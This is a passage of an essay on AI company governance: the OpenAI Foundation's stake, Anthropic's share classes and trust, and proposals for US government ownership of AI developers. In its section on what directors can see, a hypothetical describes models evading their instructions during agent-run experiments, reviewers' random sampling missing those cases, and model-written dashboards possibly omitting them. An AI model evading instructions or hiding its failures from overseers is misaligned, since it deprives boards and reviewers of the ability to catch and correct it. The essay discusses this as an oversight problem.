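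The foundation loses money only if the new investors underpay. If the company is worth $500 billion before the first sale and the investors pay half price for a 10% stake worth $55.6 billion, the value of the foundation's stake falls from $130 billion to $123.5 billion. The company's directors set the price. The foundation can replace them, but the sale will already have happened, and most of them also sit on the foundation's board.

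Dilution also makes it easier for the other shareholders to remove a director whom the foundation supports. If every share has one vote, they need about 90% of their own votes to do so while the foundation has 26%, and about 84% once it has 21.1%. The foundation's power to appoint directors does not shrink, because no new share issue affects the Class N stock without the foundation's consent.

### The argument over the exchange

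OpenAI's case rests mainly on timing. Its board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit committed $25 billion, about a fifth of its stake, to health research and technical protection against AI risks, but gave no dates for the spending. OpenAI also needed money. In May 2025 it wrote that training models and serving users would take "hundreds of billions of dollars" of computing power. Investors are less willing to provide that much if they can't share fully in success, and if the company fell behind, the nonprofit's right to its surplus would yield nothing.

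Another argument for the exchange is the commitment problem: a company that becomes extremely valuable might be able to ignore its obligations, both to shareholders and to holders of the old profit claim. Suppose the company has a 95% chance of ending up worth $500 billion and a 5% chance of reaching $20 trillion, and the old caps total $10 trillion. If the company always pays, the old claim is worth about $510 billion on average and the shares about $384 billion. But if the chance of being paid in the $20 trillion case is below about 47%, the shares are worth more, because far more of their value comes from the $500 billion case, in which courts can still enforce the company's obligations. The foundation can also sell shares early, which it could not do with surplus profits that did not yet exist.

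This is a good reason to want some present claim, but it doesn't show that 26% was a fair exchange. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He thinks the attorneys general merely reduced the loss. The table supports him if the caps were low and enormous success was reasonably likely, and it supports OpenAI if the caps were high or success on that scale was remote. Not For Private Gain is more cautious. It says the trade would be acceptable if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, but it considers that unlikely.

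Outsiders cannot determine whether the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit because the profit caps and the size of the warrant are private. The foundation's board approved the terms unanimously on the advice of independent financial advisers, and Delaware's attorney general hired her own adviser, Moelis & Company. California relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit when it accepted the terms.

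Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's most forceful use of its authority was to dismiss Altman, who was reinstated five days later. But Not For Private Gain, despite its objections, considers the safety powers a meaningful improvement on the original proposal, under which the charity would have been an ordinary minority shareholder.

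### Who can still go to court

Musk had sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he gave it money. He asked the court to remove Altman, undo the restructuring and award damages that press reports put at $79 billion to $150 billion. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

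The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the verdict form contained answers only on the time limits, so no court has decided whether OpenAI wronged its charity. Musk announced an appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that an antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft was still open. O'Keefe and colleagues expected a three-year limit to protect a Windfall Clause against shareholders who objected late. Here the same kind of limit protected a company against a donor, and a beneficiary who waits for the windfall before complaining may also be too late.

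The attorneys general are in a better position than Musk was. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries by law, and the Delaware Department of Justice takes those to be all of humanity, so someone is clearly entitled to sue. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of the foundation's right to appoint directors. The attorney general cannot veto these changes, and would have to persuade a judge to stop the foundation's board if it decided to surrender the Class N stock. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing.

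Both officials are elected, and OpenAI is a large employer. The agreement with the California Attorney General opens by listing the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and it commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there. A state that depends on the company's taxes has a reason to be lenient, and that reason gets stronger as the company grows. So far California has stayed involved. In July 2026, Bracy reported that the attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI in reply to a records request.

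Bracy still gave the foundation's stake as 26% that month. By then investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which would make the stake worth about $222 billion, though any shares sold since the restructuring would have reduced the percentage. A stock market listing would probably reduce it again. OpenAI has delayed the listing, and its president, Greg Brockman, says in The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026) that he thinks the company will be ready in 2027. A listing would also let the foundation sell shares on a public market. Selling steadily would reduce what it collects if OpenAI becomes worth $20 trillion, but also what it could lose if a company that large stopped honouring its shareholders' rights.

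## Anthropic: what shareholders, trustees and founders each control

The OpenAI Foundation has both a large block of shares and the power to choose the company's directors. Anthropic, a competitor that seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and that develops the Claude models, divides profits and power among different groups. Investors own the profits, a trust with no financial stake picks most of the board, and the founders can win almost any other shareholder vote. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a public offering at $83 a share, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can therefore hold a present claim on the company, but with very little control.

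### Five classes of share

Anthropic describes five classes of common stock in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with American regulators in October. The percentages for Amazon and Google come from the final November prospectus, which Zinner (2026) analyses in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
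| N | Business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of all stock) and Google (13.4%) | Same as Class A | None on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

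A pension fund that bought 1% of all Anthropic's stock would have about 1.4% of the Class A votes, because Amazon and Google own 28% of the stock between them and can't vote. Its share would be slightly higher once the other Class N holders are also excluded. Class A votes make up 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund would have roughly 0.7% of the total. The founders would win even if every other Class A shareholder voted against them, because they hold the remaining 50.1% of the vote and own Class A shares as well.

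The fund's shares are valuable because it can sell them on any trading day. It will probably have to sell them to get any money, because Anthropic expects to pay no dividends in the foreseeable future (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026). New share issues can dilute the fund's stake but not the votes of the trust or the founders, which don't depend on an economic stake (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

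Class N stock gives Anthropic's largest partners no vote in its elections. Seven companies, including Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Broadcom, bought $26 billion of it privately alongside the public offering. The shares generally turn into Class A when the owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who buys Amazon's shares can vote them even though Amazon can't. The partners can influence Anthropic in other ways. Zinner explains that their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on its computers, but adds that this doesn't show that any supplier has used these rights as pressure. Anthropic also depends on its partners less than it did, at least for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026.

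The founders needed Class F because they own so little of the company that, with one vote per share, they would have lost control to investors long before the listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relays an estimate that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 2%. Each founder has one vote in the company that holds the Class F share, so four of the seven can decide how to use the share.

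### The trust and its four directors

Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect a majority of the board. The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to bring experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

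Anthropic gave its reasons for creating the trust in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is, so its directors may balance profit against the public good, but only shareholders could hold them to account for how they did it. Delaware's statute on these corporations allows only shareholders to sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million was about 22,500 shares. People harmed by the company's AI cannot sue over the balance unless they also own that many shares, and judges defer to any balance that informed, disinterested directors could reasonably have chosen. Anthropic therefore let trustees with nothing to gain from the share price elect and remove directors.

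The trust can elect four of the seven directors, but Zinner notes that one of those seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trust can fill only three on its own. The trustees must also give the board's nominating committee advance notice of new trustees. Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. The Standard (2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee. On the terms that Zinner describes, she can't veto a trustee, but she will know about each appointment in advance.

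### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, because they can only elect and remove directors, as NDTV Profit points out. They would have to persuade the four directors whom the trust elects, a majority of the seven-member board, to vote him out. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. The additional approval could then matter a great deal, because without it the trust would have three reliable directors against three elected by the founders.

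The founders have no shareholder vote that would stop the four directors from dismissing Amodei, but their 50.1% lets them keep him on the board afterward by electing him to one of the other three seats. Public shareholders, Amazon and Google could neither start the dismissal nor block it.

Anthropic's employees could still try to reverse the dismissal by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's did in 2023. They might also have a lawful way to defeat the trustees behind it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who called OpenAI's restructuring a theft, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

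TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients during the OpenAI crisis that the same thing could not happen there. The company had a conventional board with duties to shareholders, and the trustees were one step removed from it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure. She told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that stability was the aim but that she could imagine something similar happening at Anthropic. At the time, the trust elected one of five directors. It now elects a majority, which makes a confrontation more likely to reach a vote.

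### Refusing a release

The structure gives the strongest protection to managers who want to hold a model back. Suppose a new model would bring in $20 billion a year, and Amodei decides that it is too dangerous to sell. Investors who objected couldn't elect a single director without the founders' consent. A lawsuit would probably fail, since the directors must weigh the public benefit and Anthropic warned investors that it might make such decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a passage in the filing about decisions that may conflict with investors' financial interests in the short, medium or long term.

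If the managers want to release the model and the trustees think it is dangerous, the trustees are in a much weaker position because they have no veto over products. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's charter gave them advance notice of certain board actions that might materially affect the business. A release that managers approve on their own authority might not require that notice. To stop the launch in time, the trustees would have to learn of the danger, convince four directors to order a delay, and replace any who disagreed. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can halt a release by its own decision.

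A delay is also easy to undo. The board can postpone a launch in March and approve it in April, with the same model and perhaps better safeguards. After a release, the company can withdraw the model but can't undo what customers have already done with it. Trustees who act late may therefore win the vote without preventing the harm.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The Harvard Law School Forum article lists three ways to amend Anthropic's trust under its original design. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees. Anthropic regarded this third route as a failsafe to protect investors from bad trustees, and the required majority was to increase as the technology became more powerful. It also called the trust,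 which was the first of its kind, a "modest experiment".

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a forum post about an earlier charter, quotes what appears to be the clause on ending the trust. The clause gave stockholders two ways to do so. One required the founders' shares together with half of the first investors' preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. The other required 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's own, so investors who together reached 85% could end the trust even if the founders opposed it. A Harvard paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's partly because of this power, but did not conclude that Anthropic had resolved the conflict between investors and mission.

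Since the listing, the failsafe has exposed the trust mainly to the people the trust supervises, rather than to its investors. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors can't pass anything in it without them. If the old 85% test applied to today's general vote, the founders would need about 70% of the Class A votes to meet it, so they would have to seek public shareholders' support. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can turn to employees instead, and the failsafe is presumably one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote.

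In defense of this arrangement, Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they did leave OpenAI to build a company with safety as its stated purpose. Employees know more about the models than any trustee, and they might stop a trust that had become captured or careless. But the trust exists for cases when insiders are wrong, and employees with shares lose money when a release is delayed. If the trustees tried to stop a launch that founders and employees both wanted, those two groups could prevent them from doing so.

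Earlier critics of the trust had a similar suspicion. In a comment on the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one reader distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. OpenAI's board failed in practice in 2023. A trust is flawed by design if its beneficiaries' adversaries can vote it down, although a high enough threshold for that vote would make the flaw much less serious.

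The founders' position is temporary. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that only continuing founders vote in the company that holds the Class F share. If two left, three of the remaining five could therefore direct that company. Once most have gone, the Class F stock disappears. The Standard reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. A hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace the directors shareholders choose, and the trust would still elect the majority of the board.

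Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that stage, but this doesn't greatly reassure him because he thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock. Even if the stock passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the public benefit provisions would still bind the directors. But the new holder would choose the directors who interpret those provisions, and only shareholders could sue the directors.

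### The public benefit fund

The trust can't give anyone a share of the profits, since its stock has no economic rights. Anthropic would do that separately through an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is to receive 5% of the company's shares under the October filing, Kahawatungu reports. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before the listing, those shares would be worth about $75 billion.

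The fund has a present claim as soon as it holds the shares. Its stake is much smaller than the OpenAI Foundation's 26%, and new share issues could dilute it. Because no dividends are expected, the fund would have to sell shares to pay for anything. Its independence depends on who appoints its managers and who can dismiss them. If Anthropic's board does both, the fund is a large corporate giving programme, and the public has only the company's word about how it will use the money. Independent managers could sell the shares early and spend the proceeds even if the company later regretted the gift.

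Anthropic's leaders have also personally pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. The prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven founders, including some options and other interests. At the offer price, these were worth about $141 billion. Eighty percent of that is about $113 billion, 1.5 times the size of the fund. But the donations are deferred, and the seven founders decide when to make them.

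### What a director can see and stop

The right to choose directors is useful only to the extent that the directors know what the company is doing. On paper they can find out almost anything, because Delaware law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Shareholders have a narrower right. Trustees aren't directors, so they depend mainly on notices and on what the company or its directors tell them.

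In practice, directors depend on others too. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both know how to supervise a large organisation, but neither can personally check how a model behaves. Checking will get harder if Anthropic's plans succeed. Mowshowitz says the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. The more research the models do, the more of the evidence about them will come from the models, perhaps including the summaries that directors read.

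In a hypothetical month, AI agents run 50,000 experiments, and a model evades its instructions in 25 of them. A reviewer who reads 200 experiments at random has less than a one in ten chance of finding any of the 25, and would have to read about 5,650 to have a 95% chance. No part-time director will read that many, and a dashboard prepared by a model might leave out the cases that matter.

Outside experts embedded in the company could search for such cases instead of sampling at random. Dario Amodei proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Mowshowitz finds the same division in the prospectus, where Anthropic will accept evaluators even if other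 companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

The pledge would greatly improve the board's information if the evaluators could choose what to examine and report directly to the safety committee and the trustees. If they report only to managers, their findings go through the people whose decisions they are meant to test. Evaluators also have no vote, so they can warn the board about a dangerous model but can't stop its release. No one outside Anthropic can compel it to keep them, so it could shorten or end their access if it found them inconvenient. The trustees would then have to decide whether that was worth a fight over the board.

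The White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for something similar. Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic's safety and risk committee seems to fit that description. An auditor could tell the committee whether staff follow the company's own rules, but a model could be dangerous even if everyone had followed them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would break a promise to the president without breaching a contract.

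Even a well-informed director needs the votes of three others to order a halt, and the order then has to reach someone who can shut down the computers. If AI agents do most of the research, the board would need fewer people to carry out its orders, and a mass resignation would threaten it less. But managers would also need fewer people to defy the board, and the few who controlled the agents could continue the work after the directors had voted to stop it.

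## Proposals for the United States government to own shares in AI developers

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both need courts or public officials to protect their rights against the companies they oversee. A government is better placed because it makes the laws and can collect shares as a tax. In 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator from Vermont, both argued that the American public should own part of the country's AI companies. Altman reportedly suggested that the leading developers hand over 5% of their shares. Sanders introduced a bill under which the government would take 50% and vote those shares.

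### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund and the 5% stake

An April 2026 OpenAI policy paper called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI produces. According to the passage quoted in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to seed the fund, which could then invest in both AI developers and businesses that use AI. Investing in both is sensible because, if competition pushes down the price of AI, most of the gains will go to the companies that use it, and a fund that owned only developers would miss them.

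A more specific idea surfaced over the summer. Thubron relays a report that senior officials had talked with AI companies about voluntary gifts of shares, and that Altman had first raised the idea with Donald Trump in 2025. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, attributes the proposed stake of 5% to the Financial Times. Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) reports that Altman wanted other leading companies to put similar stakes into a government-run fund. In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

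At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 342 million residents, but nobody would receive that amount as a payment. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each resident would get about $6 a year. Even if OpenAI became worth $20 trillion, the yearly payment would be only about $146.

Nobody has published the terms, so it isn't clear whether the shares would carry votes, whether the government could sell them, or who would give them up. If OpenAI created new shares, every existing holder's percentage would fall by a twentieth, and the OpenAI Foundation's would go from 26% to 24.7%. About $11 billion of the $42.6 billion would then move from a foundation that already exists to benefit all of humanity to the government of one country.

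### Half of every class of share

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a tax on large AI companies that they could pay only in newly created shares. A company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains, so a shareholder who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The shares would go into a fund under a new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI.

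The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. Companies that also do other business would have 90 days to separate the AI part, and no company in another line of business could own the AI part afterwards. Read literally, the bill would force Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI, within the same 90 days. A company would struggle to avoid the tax by moving abroad, because the bill generally treats it as American if most of its shareholders stay the same or if its managers and a significant part of its business stay in the United States.

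The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a one-time tax, but under the bill's text a company would also owe the fund an extra share for every share it issued later, including those it gives to staff. Suppose a company worth $800 billion, half of which belongs to the fund, raises $40 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $840 billion, and the fund's half grows from $400 billion to $420 billion. The new investors would not have paid $40 billion for shares worth less than that, so the earlier private shareholders' stake falls from $400 billion to $380 billion. This protects the fund completely against dilution, but it would give a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computers a strong reason to borrow the money instead of selling shares.

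The fund would receive half of each class of share, including the special classes that the companies' founders designed to keep outsiders from taking control. At Anthropic, it would hold as much Class T stock as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so neither could elect that class's directors without the other's agreement. It would also have half of the general vote, so it would win whenever some private shareholders didn't vote. At OpenAI, it would hold as much Class N stock as the foundation, and the two would have to agree on new directors.

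The commission would appoint representatives to each board. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if this hurt the company's profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Sanders wants them to be able to stop harmful projects. A government director who tried might face a threat of mass resignation, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, but employees would have fewer places to go because the same fund would own half of every large American competitor.

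### What residents would receive

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies companies worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute about $1.2 trillion, if OpenAI is valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at the $1.5 trillion that Reuters expected before its listing. The rest would have to come from other companies, presumably chipmakers and the AI businesses of the big technology groups. A 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per resident. If the same companies gave 5% of their shares instead, the same payout rate would yield about $100 per resident.

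The fund would have more trouble getting cash than getting shares. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would together have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get its $350 billion. Anthropic expects to pay no dividends, and Sanders accepts that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. The commission could use its votes to demand dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on research and computers.

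The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments or on services such as health care and housing. It doesn't guarantee anyone a payment, because Congress would still have to pass the spending, and a later Congress could spend less or nothing. Sanders's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a dividend from the state's oil wealth for decades.

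RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) argues that a cash benefit lasts only while it is politically convenient, whereas owners are harder to dispossess. Under Sanders's bill, the fund owns the shares, and individual residents have none to sell. Giving everyone shares directly would make residents owners, but RadicalxChange points to Russia in the 1990s, where well-placed buyers acquired citizens' shares cheaply within weeks. A collective fund prevents that kind of loss but leaves each resident dependent on Congress.

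### What Washington has done with Intel and US Steel

The federal government already owns parts of many companies, and two of its holdings from 2025 work in opposite ways.

| Holding | Claim on profits | Say in decisions | What the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 5% of OpenAI | About $42.6 billion in shares | Not announced | Nothing |
| Sanders's bill | Half of each company | Half the votes, plus directors | Nothing |
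| Intel | 9.9% of the shares | No board seats | $8.9 billion |
| US Steel "golden share" | None | Vetoes over some decisions | Approval of a takeover |

In August 2025 Trump called on Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over his past business ties to China, and days later announced that Intel would sell the government a stake of about 10%, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of the price was money that Intel was already due to receive. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) breaks it down into $5.7 billion of grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure chipmaking.

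The government has used the Intel stake mainly as an investment. When Intel announced the deal, it said the government would have no board seats and would vote with Intel's directors on most matters. The holding was worth as much as $61 billion at its peak and about $41 billion after a sell-off, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Even the lower figure is more than four times what the government paid, and close to what 5% of OpenAI would be worth. The gain is a good test of whether public ownership leads to payments to the public, and so far it hasn't. In June, Gioino (2026) observed in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* that the administration had done everything Sanders wanted except give the wealth to the people.

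The golden share in US Steel, by contrast, has no value as an investment. The government demanded it as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and can use it to veto decisions such as closing plants. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had used this power to make US Steel abandon a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois.

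A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over the release of a dangerous model. Because the share would earn nothing, the government would have no financial reason to approve the release, an advantage over owning 5% or 50% of the shares. But Granite City shows that officials will use a veto for whatever they care about, and politicians can see jobs at a particular plant more easily than a flaw in a model.

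### Owning the companies and regulating them

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee but now has a personal stake in the teams. It could favour companies in which it owns shares when it awards contracts or writes rules. For example, the government decides which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, so an official who relaxed the export rules would raise the value of any stake the government held in the company.

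Some of this conflict already exists, because the federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and so gains when companies do well. A 5% stake would raise its interest in each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60. On these figures, the objection is weak against Altman's idea but strong against Sanders's bill.

A large public stake in AI companies could also give people a personal reason to oppose safety rules. Suppose a new testing requirement cuts the value of AI companies by 10%. A government with 5% of OpenAI would lose $4.3 billion on paper, and few voters would notice. A $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each resident would fall by about $100. RadicalxChange reports a similar worry from a discussion it hosted, that a public which earns money from AI might stop objecting to how companies use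 it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that a fund appeals to the companies partly because it might shield them from regulation and competition.

Sanders would answer that control is the purpose of his bill. Roll Call quotes him as wanting the public to be able "to stand up and say no", and he thinks Altman's version wouldn't allow that. A small stake without votes would indeed give the government a financial interest in AI companies and no new way to restrain them. With half the votes, the commission could order a delay that a regulator might lack the authority to impose. Its duty to promote public safety would also make it harder for commissioners to justify putting dividends first, although the bill lists financial solvency as a goal too and doesn't rank the goals.

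Another difficulty, raised by the American Action Forum, is that one shareholder with representatives on the boards of all the main competitors could lead them to coordinate, which competition law tries to prevent. The bill prohibits the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates competitors, but every representative would be pursuing the same goals. If all of them voted to delay a risky kind of model, it would be hard to say whether they had coordinated. The possibility of such a delay would make the bill more attractive to anyone worried about an AI race.

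### Bailouts and falling prices

A government that owns half of an industry may be unwilling to let any of its companies fail. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, calls the combination of control and an incentive to prevent failure a recipe for disaster. The bill forbids the commission to spend the fund's money on rescuing an AI company, but Congress could use other money, and members whose constituents receive $1,000 a year from the fund would be under pressure to do so. Still, governments also rescue companies that they don't own. In 2008 the US government supported hundreds of banks in which it had held no shares. A government that might have to pay for a rescue anyway could reasonably want a share of the profits in good years.

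The value of such a fund could fall quickly. AI shares around the world lost more than $6 trillion between 30 September and 6 November 2026, according to figures from the index company MSCI reported in International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026). If Sanders's fund had existed and lost a fifth of its value, it would have shrunk from $7 trillion to $5.6 trillion, and the payment per resident would eventually have fallen from about $1,000 to about $820. The first year's cut would be smaller because the bill bases payouts on the average of twelve month-end values. A fall nine months into the year would reduce that year's payment only to about $970.

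Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so taxpayers would not lose any money they had put in. But whoever owns half of a company bears half of its losses, and families who relied on the payment would be hurt by them. OpenAI's plan for a fund that also invests in other kinds of business would reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much while AI companies make up so much of the stock market.

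Many Americans already own AI shares through their pensions, and the bill would cost them money. International Business Times cites an estimate that public pension funds, which serve teachers, police officers and other government workers, hold up to $706.6 billion in AI-related assets. If the full amount were in companies subject to the tax, the new shares would halve the value of the funds' existing ones, a loss of about $353 billion.

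### Who would run the fund

Under the Senate bill, the president would appoint the seven commissioners, choosing four from names supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from names supplied by the Speaker of the House. The Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, couldn't own shares in AI companies, and couldn't work for one within five years of leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

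These safeguards are better than those for the existing stakes. DeHaven told CBS News that the administration assembled its portfolio without approval from Congress, and Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complained in Mint that the administration has many dealmakers and no chief investment officer. But under the bill, the majority leader and the Speaker may both belong to the president's party. The bill also doesn't stagger the commissioners' terms, so if the first seven take office together, a single president could replace all of them five years later.

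The protection against dismissal also depends on the courts, and the Trump administration has argued that presidents may remove members of independent commissions at will. If a president could do that here, one person would control half of the votes in every large AI company in the country. That would concentrate power more than the arrangement Sanders set out to break up, in which he said fewer than a dozen technology "oligarchs" were deciding the future of AI.

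### Would the courts allow it?

Shareholders would almost certainly sue. They would argue that the levy, though called a tax, takes half of their companies in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. They could also argue that it is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, presumably to counter this argument. In Flint v. Stone Tracy (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, but that tax took 1% of income and gave the government no seats on corporate boards. In Moore v. United States (2024), the Court declined to say whether Congress may tax holdings or wealth, so the outcome is uncertain.

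The legal dispute also reflects a disagreement about whether AI is a public resource. Gioino reports the Cato Institute's objection that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources that already belonged to the state, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. Sanders argues in the bill's findings that AI is itself a public resource, because companies built it from the books, songs, computer code and conversations of many generations. RadicalxChange describes a similar idea in an internal Anthropic memo from 2021, which proposed giving the people whose work trains a model equity in it, and notes that Dario Amodei took the proposal seriously. Sanders's argument would justify paying authors everywhere, but his fund would pay only people in the United States.

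A voluntary gift of 5% would avoid the constitutional problem. Directors would still have to persuade a court that giving away $42.6 billion of shares was reasonable, as directors of Windfall Clause signatories would. They might argue that the gift earned goodwill in Washington, but the wish for that goodwill is also the reason to doubt that the gift would be wholly voluntary. Intel's chief executive, for example, agreed to the company's deal with the government days after the president demanded his resignation.

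### After the midterm elections

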